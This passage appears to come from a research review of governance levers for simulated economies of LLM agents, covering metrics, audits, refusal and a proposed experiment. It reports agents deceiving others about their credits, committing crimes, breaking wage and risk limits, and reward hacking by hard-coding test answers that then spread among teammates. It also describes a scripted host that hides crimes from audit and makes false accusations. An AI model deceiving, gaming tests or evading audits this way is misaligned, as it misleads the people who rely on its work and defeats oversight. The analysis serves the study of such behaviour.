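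The counts do not establish that Anchor retaliated against agents for reporting it. If Anchor had chosen its victims evenly, each of the nine other agents would have suffered about 11% of its crimes. Crimes against reporters made up between 10% and 14% of all crimes in the four conditions, so reporters may have been just some of the many agents that Anchor attacked. A better test would compare how often Anchor attacked the same agent before and after the report. Either way, reporting did not protect anyone, and a victim that expected reprisals would have had a reason to stay silent. Refusal avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on victims reporting crimes.

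### A host that cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. Agents that trade with one another often belong to different companies, and one of those companies may run the platform. Study 4 therefore divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and C had four, including Anchor. The town was set to refuse all crimes, and agents could report any that got through.

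In two conditions, C was the central host. It ran the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. The other two conditions had no host, and each organisation ran its own copy of the CoordX software. An action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's accepted it. A report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused agent's could find the crime in the record.

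For each arrangement, the researchers ran one condition in which C was honest and one in which it cheated. The cheating was a fixed script, not the agents' idea. C let its agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log and, every four hours, had one of its agents accuse a random agent of A or B of intimidation. Each condition had five two-day runs.

| Condition | Crimes, all by C's agents | Refused attempts | False accusations upheld |
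|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None made |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Record checked by every organisation, C honest | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Record checked by every organisation, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host did everything that the shared record did. When the host cheated, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints about these crimes, and C upheld none of them. C also made false accusations and upheld them all, and each led to a fine for an innocent agent.

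With the shared record, the same script failed. C's software marked 79 crimes by C's agents as acceptable, but A's and B's software applied the same rules, found that the crimes broke them, and refused to approve them. The false accusations failed because the organisation that had to confirm them found no crime in the record.

Most of these results follow from the rules, so the researchers list them as checks on the design rather than hypotheses. The study is useful mainly because it measures how much participants lose by relying on an operator that turns out to be dishonest. The mediator in Ng and Shen's marketplace is also a central host, and its good results depended on a program that never cheated.

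### How the victims responded

The researchers made two wrong predictions about the agents of A and B under the cheating host. They expected these agents to stop filing complaints that achieved nothing, but the agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the number of crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers also expected them to retaliate, but they attempted 5 crimes against C's agents, compared with 6 under the honest host. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents from the town, although agents could have done so.

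The researchers infer from this that current agents cannot be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. The prompt weakens that inference. In all four conditions, the agents were told in the prompt that the town refuses crime tools and proves reported crimes from the record. This was false under the cheating host, and the agents could learn that only from experience. An agent that believed the prompt had good reason to keep complaining and would not try a punch, because it would expect the town to refuse it. No agent proposed removing C's agents, which is better evidence for the inference, but two days may be too short for a political response.

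### What the shared record still leaves open

C's script did not include every way to cheat. It applied the rules honestly to the agents of A and B, but it could have refused all their actions. Because each action needed the consent of every other organisation, this would have brought A and B to a standstill. They could have proved from the record that C was misapplying the rules, but under the town's procedure their actions would still not have taken effect. A majority vote would remove this veto, but two organisations could then agree to let each other's crimes through.

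Two organisations acting together might have defeated the existing check on accusations. When C falsely accused an agent of A, only B could block the accusation. If B had also claimed to find the crime, A's agent would presumably have been fined. The researchers tested one cheating organisation among three, and the agents could not attack the protocol itself.

The comparison also leaves out remedies less drastic than a shared record. The participants could hire a host that has no agents in the town, or keep their own copies of the log so that they can detect deletions. Either would probably have made some of C's cheating harder. Study 4 gives no reason to replace the central host on a platform that all participants already trust.

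A shared record also controls only the actions that are checked against it. In the town, one simulation carried out every action and waited for the organisations' verdicts. A real agent may be able to act through another service that doesn't check the record. For example, a record shared with PocketOS's trading partners would not have stopped the coding agent that deleted the company's database.

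### Crimes that have their own tool

Refusal worked so well in CoordX World partly because every crime was a separate tool, so the rule only had to recognise which tool an agent was using. It removed 4 of the 39 tools, chosen because they were crimes, and honest agents lost nothing they needed. The studies therefore do not measure how much refusal hinders honest agents. The researchers cite CaMeL, a security design that strictly limits what a single agent can do, as an indication that the effect can be noticeable. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of a set of benchmark tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

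Agents in a market can usually commit offences with the same tools they use for honest trade. A seller that lists a poor car as mint uses the same function as an honest seller, and so does a firm that raises its price to match a rival's. A CoordX type can check who is acting, the entry's form and what happened before, but it can verify a description only if the record contains the evidence. The town's agents could also use permitted tools to insult or mislead one another, or to agree to act against a third agent. The researchers did not measure this behaviour.

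The study of the simulated town recommends refusal for actions that must never happen, and punishment based on signed evidence for harmful actions that nobody can identify in advance. In a market, the second group includes most fraud and collusion, for which the town's evidence is weakest. Signed records could still help by showing an auditor exactly what a seller promised about a car, for example, but somebody would have to inspect the car to check whether the promise was true.

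## What welfare, toxicity and collusion scores count and leave out

The simulated town's researchers could count crimes exactly because each type of crime had its own tool. In most simulated economies, experimenters have to construct a score for harm or benefit, and how they construct it can determine which governance method seems to work.

### Welfare without the outsiders

SWARM calculates welfare by adding up the agents' payoffs. Harmful interactions also damage outsiders, but that damage enters the sum only if the experimenter charges the agents for it. Aiersilan and Savitt tested six charges, from zero to the full expected harm. Welfare fell from 262 with no charge to 97 with a half charge and −67 with a full charge, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. They describe this as a collapse and conclude that a full charge makes the economy unsustainable.

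The payoff formulas point to a different explanation. Toxicity and its spread between seeds were identical to four decimal places in every setting, so the agents almost certainly did the same things each time, and only the charge changed. In the formulas, the agent that proposes an interaction pays a share of its expected harm, and so does the agent that accepts it. If both pay the same share ρ, then

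reported welfare = W₀ − 2ρH

where W₀ is the agents' total payoff with no charge and H is the total harm to outsiders. Going from no charge to a full charge lowered welfare by 329.6, which is 2H, so H is about 164.8. With no charge, the score leaves this harm out. A half charge to each agent counts it once, and a full charge to each counts it twice.

| Share charged to each agent | Reported welfare | Harm to outsiders | Charges collected | Total for everyone |
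|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262.1 | −164.8 | 0 | 97.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.3 | −164.8 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 1 | −67.5 | −164.8 | 329.6 | 97.3 |

The last column treats the charges as money that somebody receives. SWARM simply deletes it, as it does with taxes.

All this assumes that both agents paid, which Aiersilan and Savitt do not state for this experiment, but the assumption can be checked against the toxicity figure. They give the harm from a bad interaction as 2 units, so a toxicity of 0.315 means an expected harm of 0.63 per interaction, and 164.8 units of harm imply about 262 interactions. In every SWARM scenario with that harm level, a beneficial interaction creates 2 units for the agents and a harmful one loses them 1. The average surplus per interaction is then 0.685 × 2 − 0.315 × 1 = 1.055, or about 276 in total. This is close to the reported surplus of 262, and governance costs could account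 for the gap. If only one agent had paid, there would have been 523 interactions and a surplus of 552, about twice the reported figure.

The economy was worth about 97 at every setting, so the collapse came from the accounting. An operator who took the result at face value would reject harm charges as ruinous, although these agents could have paid for all the damage they did and still had a net gain.

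If agents responded to the double charge, they would turn down some worthwhile trades. With these payoffs, an interaction benefits everyone taken together if p, the probability that it is beneficial, is above 0.6. With no charge, the two agents gain whenever p is above 0.33, so they would accept many interactions that do more harm than good. If each is charged for the full harm, they gain only when p is above 0.71, so they would reject worthwhile interactions with p between 0.6 and 0.71. The Mesa experiment, in which adaptive agents raised welfare by 137%, also used a full charge. If both agents were charged in full there too, part of that gain may have come from avoiding an excessive charge.

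SWARM's web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, reports a related oddity called the purity paradox. Populations with 20% honest agents reached 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The project calls this a "measurement artifact" that disappears once ρ is at least 0.5, where entirely honest populations lead by 43%. It also labels that level "full externality pricing", which fits the reading that two charges, each for half the harm, add up to the full harm.

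The page does not give a mechanism, but more trade among less honest agents would be enough to produce this result. Suppose honest agents complete 100 interactions with a p of 0.74, while a less honest population completes 240 with a p of 0.6. At the payoffs above, the honest agents earn 122 and do 52 units of harm, for a net benefit of 70. The others earn 192, which is 57% more, but also do 192 units of harm, for a net benefit of zero. More generally, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that until taxes, liability or regulation tie such effects to whoever causes them, there is no basis for the usual conclusion that a market's outcome is efficient.

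### How many agents, and which ones

Total welfare also grows with the number of agents. SWARM's baseline scenario has five agents and a total welfare of 181.4, or about 36 each. Its strict scenario has seven agents and a total of 108.5, or 15.5 each. Welfare in the strict scenario is therefore 40% lower in total but 57% lower per agent, though the rules are not the only reason for the gap.

The market with SWARM's threshold dancers had a total welfare of 354.8, nearly twice the baseline. It had eight agents, so welfare per agent was 44, only about a fifth above the baseline. Subtracting harm to outsiders probably puts the baseline ahead per agent. If nearly all the reported welfare is surplus from trade, the toxicity figures imply harm of roughly 99 in the baseline and 266 in the threshold-dancer market. That leaves about 16 per agent in the baseline and 11 in the threshold-dancer market.

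Studies also differ in whose payoffs they count toward welfare. SWARM includes its adversarial agents, so suspending a cheat lowers measured welfare by whatever the cheat would have earned. The study of a marketplace with 18 traders and a mediator counted only the honest traders' payoffs. Suppose a governance measure takes 10 from a cheat and returns 8 to honest victims. SWARM's method would record a loss of 2, and the marketplace study's method would record a gain of 8.

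### Toxicity when trade stops

Toxicity is an average over accepted interactions, so a market stops adding to it once trade ends. In SWARM's "adversarial red team" scenario, there were no interactions after an early phase of exploitation, yet toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300. The listing for SWARM in a catalogue of agent add-ons reports the same pattern across eleven scenarios. Where at least half the agents were adversarial, trade ended by epoch 14 and toxicity was about 0.30. Where 20% to 37.5% were adversarial, the market survived but toxicity was 0.33 to 0.37, so ranking by toxicity would rate the surviving markets as worse than the collapsed ones.

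Average toxicity can also fall while total harm rises, and this probably happened in the circuit-breaker experiment. Loosening the threshold from 0.20 to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.335 to 0.300 and raised welfare from 38 to 108. Ignoring governance costs and reputation bonuses, those figures imply about 33 interactions at the tighter threshold and 83 at the looser one. A harmful interaction does 3 units of damage in this scenario, so

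total harm at 0.20 ≈ 33 × 0.335 × 3 ≈ 33

total harm at 0.35 ≈ 83 × 0.300 × 3 ≈ 75

The estimate is rough, but total harm probably rose. It rises if the number of interactions grows by more than 12%, and the near-tripling of welfare suggests that interactions grew by more than that. The looser threshold may still be better, since the extra trade created more value than it destroyed. But an operator with a duty to limit damage to outsiders would want to know that this damage had doubled.

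The accuracy of the average depends on an uncalibrated estimate of p, which deceptive agents can inflate. The estimate can also be too low. Aiersilan and Savitt found that Claude agents with extra safety instructions were scored as slightly more toxic than others because the scorer counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation.

Toxicity scores also depend on how the signals are weighted. With SWARM's default weights, honest agents have an average toxicity of 0.26. With equal weights on the four signals, the same agents average 0.32, above the project's warning level of 0.3. Aiersilan and Savitt find it reassuring that honest agents still rank far above adversarial ones. But two of the three values of p they report for adversarial agents, 0.098 and 0.034, are lower than their formula can produce, so this check needs repeating.

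### Counting broken rules

Checking an agent's actions against legal limits avoids the need to estimate probabilities. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an LLM agent manages a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises clients, sets wages or prices goods on a platform. The agent must act through tools. Where the rule is numerical, such as a minimum wage of 2,320 yuan a month, a program compares the limit with the number the agent entered. Other cases cover deception, discrimination and misuse of private data. Eight models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

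These violation rates leave out cases where the agent did nothing, which can change them greatly. When a user asked GLM-5, the model with the lowest overall rate, to set wages below the legal minimum, it took no action 71% of the time. When it did act, 57% of its actions were violations. Counting inaction as compliance would lower that rate to 17%, and counting it as a violation would raise it to 88%.

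Ling and colleagues exclude inaction from their main rate so that a model cannot look safe by doing nothing, and they report it separately. That makes sense for a legitimate task. Here the user had asked for something illegal, so declining was arguably the right response, but GLM-5 gets no credit for it in the main rate. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, handles this better. Refusals don't lower its main rate either, but it counts justified refusals separately and classes a refusal as a lack of ability if a safe way to do the task existed.

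The same choice arises for any lever that blocks actions. *CORA* (2026), which studies agents that operate phones, defines one harm rate over all attempted steps and another over executed steps only. Suppose agents attempt 100 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a lever blocks half of each kind. Harm per attempt falls from 10% to 5%, while harm per executed action stays at 10%. Only the second rate shows that the lever is no more likely to block a harmful action than a harmless one. A lever that blocks everything scores zero on both rates, so *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends reporting safety figures together with the share of harmless tasks that agents complete.

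A count of violations also doesn't measure their size. In one EconSafeBench case, a company wants to hire 20 content reviewers at 2,180 yuan a month during a two-month probation. That is 140 yuan below the monthly minimum and would cost the workers 5,600 yuan in total. A wage of 1,000 yuan would cost them 52,800 yuan but count as the same violation. Allowances don't count toward the minimum, so paying 2,180 yuan plus the company's 250-yuan night-shift allowance is a violation, while paying 2,320 yuan with no allowance is not. The count is a reasonable measure of compliance with the law, but not of what workers receive.

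No numeric measure can identify deception by omission or understatement, so a language model judges these cases. It agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample, but on only 77% of the understatement cases, where it tended to miss violations. The near-zero rates for understated portfolio reports may therefore be too low.

The length of a test can also change the result. Ling and colleagues ran portfolio agents for 30 periods and raised the profit target every ten. GPT-5.4 kept to the limit on risky holdings for the first ten periods and broke it in all of the next twenty, so its violation rate was 67% overall but would have been zero in a ten-period test. With a fixed target, none of the eight models broke the limit.

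### Collusion and the choice of benchmark

EconSafeBench includes a collusion case in which a competitor's quote has drifted above fair value and the agent must decide whether to follow it. Seven of the eight models never broke the rule when nobody pressed them to follow. This is reassuring about single decisions, but each case tests one agent once, so it provides little evidence about whether two agents would nudge each other's prices upwards over many rounds.

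Other studies would classify the same price rise differently. *Institutional AI* bases its collusion tier on how far firms specialise, while Tran and Yu test whether a rival would punish a price cut. Even a plain price measure needs a competitive price as its benchmark. In the earlier one-product example, each unit costs 10, two competing firms charge 40 and a cartel charges 55. On a scale from 0% at the competitive price to 100% at the cartel price, the competing firms score 0% if the benchmark is 40. If the benchmark is cost, which many competitors would drive the price towards, they score (40 − 10) / (55 − 10), or 67%. Both benchmarks are defensible, but scores based on different benchmarks can't be compared.

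Crime counts also include only the offences that the rules name, and they weight each one equally. In the simulated town, replacing ten threats with five punches would have halved the count.

### Who gains and who loses

A cartel can raise the welfare score if the simulation includes only the firms. In the one-product example, collusion raises the firms' joint profit from 1,800 to 2,025. The customers' gain, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5. Firms and customers together lose 562.5, but a score that adds up only the firms' payoffs rises by 12.5%.

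Counting only customers can mislead just as badly. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested two rules on two scripted sellers in simulated hotel bookings. The rules barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and from forcing optional extras into the basic package.

| Change caused by the two rules | Buyers | Sellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller that maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
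| Seller that forces unwanted extras on buyers | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

Buyers gained exactly the same amount in both markets. A lower price alone never changes the total gain to buyers and sellers, since one side gains what the other loses. The profit-maximising seller had already been offering the best possible package at the highest price each buyer would accept, so the rules mostly moved money from the seller to buyers and also made the packages worse. With the other seller, the rules removed extras that cost more than they were worth to buyers.

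Adding up payoffs also treats a unit as equally valuable whoever gets it. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with judging a society by its worst-off member. Suppose one governance method leaves three traders with 10 each, and another leaves them with 20, 14 and 0. The second scores better on the total (34 against 30) but worse on the minimum (0 against 10). No experiment can settle which measure to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a formula with explicit weights for efficiency, for the least advantaged and for what people are able to do. It points out that most evaluations already use such weights by default, putting all the weight on efficiency.

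A single inequality index is not enough either, because the usual one, the Gini coefficient, does not change if everybody's wealth falls by the same percentage. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), switching the agents to the model gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini coefficient by 6% but cut median wealth by 23%. It also matters which groups the experimenter tracks. In the same simulation, extra demand enriched firms but never reached households, because nothing led a firm to raise wages or prices when it sold out.

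### The cost of enforcement

Most of the experiments treat enforcement as free. SWARM counts fines as lost welfare, which overstates the cost of audits, and leaves out the auditor's work, which understates it. If an audit takes 1 unit of labour and leads to a fine of 5, SWARM records a loss of 5. The economy as a whole has lost only the 1 unit of labour, because the fine is a transfer from one party to another.

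The cost could change some rankings. In the 18-trader marketplace, honest traders earned on average 347 more with the mediator than with no lever, or about 6,250 in total. They used the mediator for roughly 4,800 trades, so a cost of 1.30 per mediated trade would have cancelled this gain if their behaviour had stayed the same.

Theoretical work often includes the cost of governance. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025), a model of supervision in networks, subtracts a cost that grows with the square of monitoring intensity, so doubling monitoring quadruples the cost. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agents through a blockchain, proposes reporting the cost of governance as a percentage of a job's total cost, but so far offers only estimates.

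### Scores to report together

Zhu and Chang ask experimenters to report completed deals, buyers' gains, sellers' profits and total welfare side by side. With the largest language model they tested, the two rules appeared to raise welfare by 23.8, though the true effect could have been zero. About three quarters of that apparent gain came from more completed bookings and little from better ones, which is why completed deals should be reported alongside welfare.

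Their list suits a market where only the buyer and seller are affected. Comparing governance levers also requires figures for outsiders, offences and enforcement.

| Score | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Completed and blocked interactions per agent | Mistaking a market that has shut down for a safe one |
| Average payoff for each group, including the worst-off | Overlooking losses to honest traders or customers |
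| Harm to outsiders, in total and per completed interaction | Missing a rise in total harm when the average falls |
| Offences by type and size, with refused attempts and the benchmark used | Treating a change of offence or of definition as an improvement |
| Net welfare | Counting harm twice or not at all, or treating enforcement as free |

Net welfare here means

agents' payoffs + taxes, fines and charges collected − harm to outsiders − cost of running the lever

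with customers counted among the agents if the simulation gives them payoffs, and among the outsiders if it does not. Money that the simulation has already paid to another agent, such as compensation to a victim, should not be added a second time.

SWARM already logs each interaction with its estimated p and the penalties charged, so its developers could calculate most of these scores from existing runs. They would need a separate estimate of what each lever costs to run. The harm figures will stay doubtful until somebody checks p against human judgements.

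## Comparing levers across different agent populations

An experimenter with a good set of scores can compare levers within one simulation, but the ranking may not hold in another because a lever's value depends on what the agents would have done without it. For example, a rule against theft achieves nothing in a population that never steals.

### One town, five populations

Emergence World, the original version of the simulated town, shows how much can depend on the choice of model. Akkil and colleagues ran it with five populations of ten agents. Four populations each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models. Every world had the same roles, written rules and starting resources, and each run lasted 15 simulated days. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that nothing enforced the rules and that reporting a crime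 had no effect.

| Population | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | Extreme | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. Fortune (2026) reports 183 crimes in that time. Akkil and colleagues counted a deception only if the town's records contradicted the agent. Typically, an agent told others it had run out of credits and would shut down, while the ledger showed it still had some. The Claude world had the most confirmed deceptions, but it lasted almost four times as long as the Grok world, and the two had about the same number per day.

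Akkil and colleagues didn't test any levers, but these outcomes suggest that the best lever would differ from world to world. Refusing every use of a crime tool would have prevented many crimes in the Grok and Gemini worlds but none in the Claude world. An audit that compared pleas for credits with the ledger would have exposed all 18 deceptions in the Claude world but done little about the violence in the Grok world. Neither lever would have saved the GPT-5-mini agents, who died out after committing few crimes and casting no votes.

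The table describes one run per population. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcome, but the amount of crime in the later copy of the town varied widely between runs under the same rules.

Grok agents' behavior also varied with the mix of models in their world. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok world and 0.4% in the mixed world, where only three of the ten roles ran on Grok. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of more law-abiding neighbors, but the difference in roles could also explain it. Comparing those three roles in both worlds, which the published logs should allow, would show how much of the drop the neighbors can explain.

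Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed world. Anchor, which committed most crimes in the all-Grok copy, ran on Gemini in the mixed world and committed three. An operator who chose to monitor only Anchor based on the all-Grok copy would have missed nearly all the crimes in the mixed world.

### Trading rules that suit one model

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides direct evidence that a ranking of rules can change with the model. In its market, four buyers value a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent trades at most one unit per period. The best possible result is three trades, worth (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

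Chupilkin changed only the rules of exchange:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive in random order, and each can accept a standing offer or post a new one.
- With posted offers, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them. With posted bids, the roles are reversed.
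- In bargaining, random pairs each make one proposal and trade if the two proposals are compatible.

The table gives the percentage of the possible 120 that each model's agents achieved, over ten markets of five periods.

| Trading rule | Average | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
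| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The continuous double auction was the best rule for Claude and the worst for Gemini. An operator who chose it based on Claude's results and then opened the market to Gemini agents would get 35% of the possible gains instead of 100%. The average across models is also an unsafe guide, because GPT-5 mini is the only model whose results put the five rules in the same order as the average.

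These are trading rules without penalties. The effect of an audit or a cap might depend less on the model. Chupilkin also used a single set of values and costs, so the rankings might differ in other markets even with the same models.

### When cheating spreads

Evidence on measures against cheating comes from teams of coding agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

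For gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Removing an early cheat could therefore prevent many later ones in a population of gpt-5.6-luna agents but none in a population of Claude Opus 5.5 agents.

The same countermeasure also worked better on some models than others. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell by 42 percentage points with gpt-4.1 (from 86% to 44%), by 29 with gpt-5.6-terra and by 14 with gpt-5.6-luna.

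Two of the experiments resemble audits. In one, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In the other, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. An audit can therefore catch nearly every offence and still let cheating spread if the offence stays in the record as an example to copy. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

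Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to follow the spread of cheating. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, no agent followed the planted cheater in any of 3,055 submissions. Contagion therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and it may be weaker or stronger in trade than in programming.

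When agents copy one another, they are not independent observations, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs, not the number of agents in each run. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to one another. Based on Vaid's counts, these figures appear to come from two networks of each kind, with 382 live agents per kind. If those agents were independent, the gap would be 2.4 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as real. But one well-placed early cheat can shift a whole network, and two networks of each kind are too few to rule out that explanation. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect this difference.

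### The share of hostile agents

If cheating spreads, the number of agents that start it matters too. *SWARM*, the software package's page, reports a sharp change when between 37.5% and 50% of agents are hostile. Beyond that point the economy collapses, and tuning the governance levers only delays this. *SWARM*, the project's web page, puts the threshold at 50%.

The range probably reflects which scenarios the project happened to run. In a market of eight agents, 37.5% is three hostile agents and 50% is four. Aiersilan and Savitt describe one scenario with each number, and only the market with four stopped trading. But the markets also differed in other ways. Two of the four hostile agents in the failed market could adapt to suspensions, while the surviving market was a test of SWARM's collusion detector. The package page calls collusion detection "the critical lever", so the detector may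 have helped that market survive. To locate a threshold, an experimenter would have to replace honest agents with hostile ones one at a time and change nothing else.

Near any such threshold, the ranking of levers depends on how long the experiment runs. If one lever delays collapse until epoch 12 and another until epoch 18, a 10-epoch test will show no difference between them, a 15-epoch test will show the second doing better, and a 25-epoch test will show that the market collapses under both.

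There may be no universal threshold. *Critical Mass*, a mostly theoretical paper, derives the point at which collusion becomes self-sustaining from the number of agents, how densely they are linked and how much they can communicate. For example, a market that tolerates 40% hostile agents when each agent has three partners might fail at 20% when every agent can message every other.

Population size can also matter by itself. Anthropic had swarms of agents build computer games for 12 hours. As the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of their proposed code changes made it into the game, and the decline was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger populations may have different problems, so a ranking of levers based on 10 agents may not hold for 80.

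### Checking the simulation

A ranking that held in every simulated population could still fail on a real platform. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* cites Larooij and Törnberg's criticism that validation is the weak point of simulations with generative AI agents, and presents its bookkeeping as an answer. The simulated economy has 100 agents, and money can enter or leave only through a fixed set of channels. The total money exactly matched the sum of the agents' balances at each of 41,328 recorded steps in 91 runs. One program checked every run when it finished. A second, written in a different programming language, recalculated the results from the raw data and confirmed that each agent's change in wealth equalled the sum of its transactions.

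These checks show that the simulation did what its makers intended, and its ledger was correct to the last rupee. Validation usually also involves testing whether the simulated agents behave like whatever they stand for. By that test, the town's agents are poor stand-ins for people. They spent only 3% to 4% of an unexpected gift of money, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right and not just as models of human society. For an operator who wants to govern AI agents, the right comparison is with agents already in use. Records of x402 payments are one possible source of data, although they show what agents paid and not what they were told to do.

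Careful bookkeeping also matters because an apparent difference between two models may come from the software around them. When the town's researchers switched to gpt-oss-20b, a fault in the software that reads the model's answers corrupted between 16% and 35% of its actions. A short limit on answer length also contributed to malformed output in 24% of cases. If they had compared the models before fixing these problems, they would have blamed gpt-oss-20b for the errors.

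### A fair comparison in 480 runs

An experiment to rank levers across populations could use a simulated market of 20 LLM agents and four levers: audits, identity checks, budget caps, and monitoring with a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker is included because monitoring alone does nothing to an agent. Each lever is either on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Running every combination with ten seeds in each of three populations would take 16 × 10 × 3 = 480 runs.

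| Population | Models | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A | One model | All 20 agents maximise profit |
| B | The same model | Six agents try to defraud the others; 14 maximise profit |
| C | Four models, five agents each | All 20 agents maximise profit |

Populations B and C each differ from A in one respect, so a change in the ranking can be traced to that difference. Six hostile agents make up 30% of the population, which is below the shares at which SWARM's markets collapsed. Agents in all three populations can open extra accounts, because otherwise an identity check would have nothing to prevent.

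The experiment would take a large but feasible amount of computing. The 91 runs of the town's economy used 21.5 billion tokens, or about 2.4 million per agent per run. At that rate, 480 runs with 20 agents each would use about 23 billion. Such plans can shrink, as the town study's did from 30 seeds per condition to nine, partly because the runs were made longer.

### Pairing the runs and matching the costs

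Every combination uses the same ten seeds, so the experimenter can compare settings seed by seed, which can greatly improve precision. In SWARM, auditing a quarter of all interactions lowered average welfare by 3.4, but welfare varied so much between the five seeds that the standard error of this difference is about 8 if the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated. If seeds with high welfare under one setting nearly always had high welfare under the other, with a correlation of 0.95, comparing the runs seed by seed would reduce the standard error to about 2. With ten seeds it would be about 1.4, small enough to distinguish a loss of 3.4 from chance variation. Aiersilan and Savitt could make the seed-by-seed comparison from their existing runs.

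Ten seeds, unlike five, are also enough for a simple test of whether all the pairs differ in the same direction. If a lever makes no difference, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n pairs, which is 6.25% for five pairs and 0.2% for ten. Five pairs therefore miss the usual 5% standard even when they all agree. With LLM agents, the two runs in each pair will be less closely matched, because a seed fixes the market's random draws but not the model's answers, as the cloned-market tests with OpenAI's models showed.

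The levers also have to be compared at equally burdensome settings, or the comparison may only show which one the experimenter set most strictly. SWARM's published figures make this roughly possible. The table shows what happened when Aiersilan and Savitt tightened each lever from its loosest setting.

| Lever and new setting | Welfare lost | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of 25% of interactions | 3.4 | +0.001 |
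| Reputation decay of 5% per epoch | 3.5 | +0.003 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.50 | 3.1 | +0.006 |
| Transaction tax of 15% | 37.4 | +0.011 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.35 | 38.5 | −0.027 |

The circuit breaker is clearly better than the tax when the welfare loss is about 38 units, but it ranks last of the three levers when the loss is about 3 units, although differences this small could be chance. The published result that only the breaker lowered toxicity therefore applies to a breaker with a large welfare loss. An operator willing to give up only 3 units of welfare would have no reason to choose the breaker.

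In the 480-run design, the experimenter would first calibrate each lever in pilot runs with only honest agents, adjusting it until those agents lost, say, 3% of net welfare. For an identity check, the experimenter could adjust a verification fee. The pilots would use only honest agents so that the lever's benefits don't offset the measured loss. Testing four settings per lever, with five seeds in each population, would add 240 runs.

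### Testing combinations

Running all 16 combinations shows whether levers help or hinder one another. For two levers, the interaction is

harm with both − harm with the first only − harm with the second only + harm with neither

Suppose harm is 100 with no levers, 80 with audits alone, 95 with identity checks alone and 40 with both. The interaction is 40 − 80 − 95 + 100 = −35, so the pair prevents 35 more units of harm than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen because identity checks stop a fined seller from returning under another name. An experimenter who tested one lever at a time would rank identity checks low and might drop them.

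Running every combination would have measured SWARM's audits without the breaker and provided the missing test of the strict population with every lever off.

Each lever is on in eight combinations and off in eight that are otherwise identical, so ten seeds give 80 pairs per population for estimating its average effect. Pairs that share a seed may resemble one another, so it is safer to average the eight pairs from each seed first and treat the ten averages as the data.

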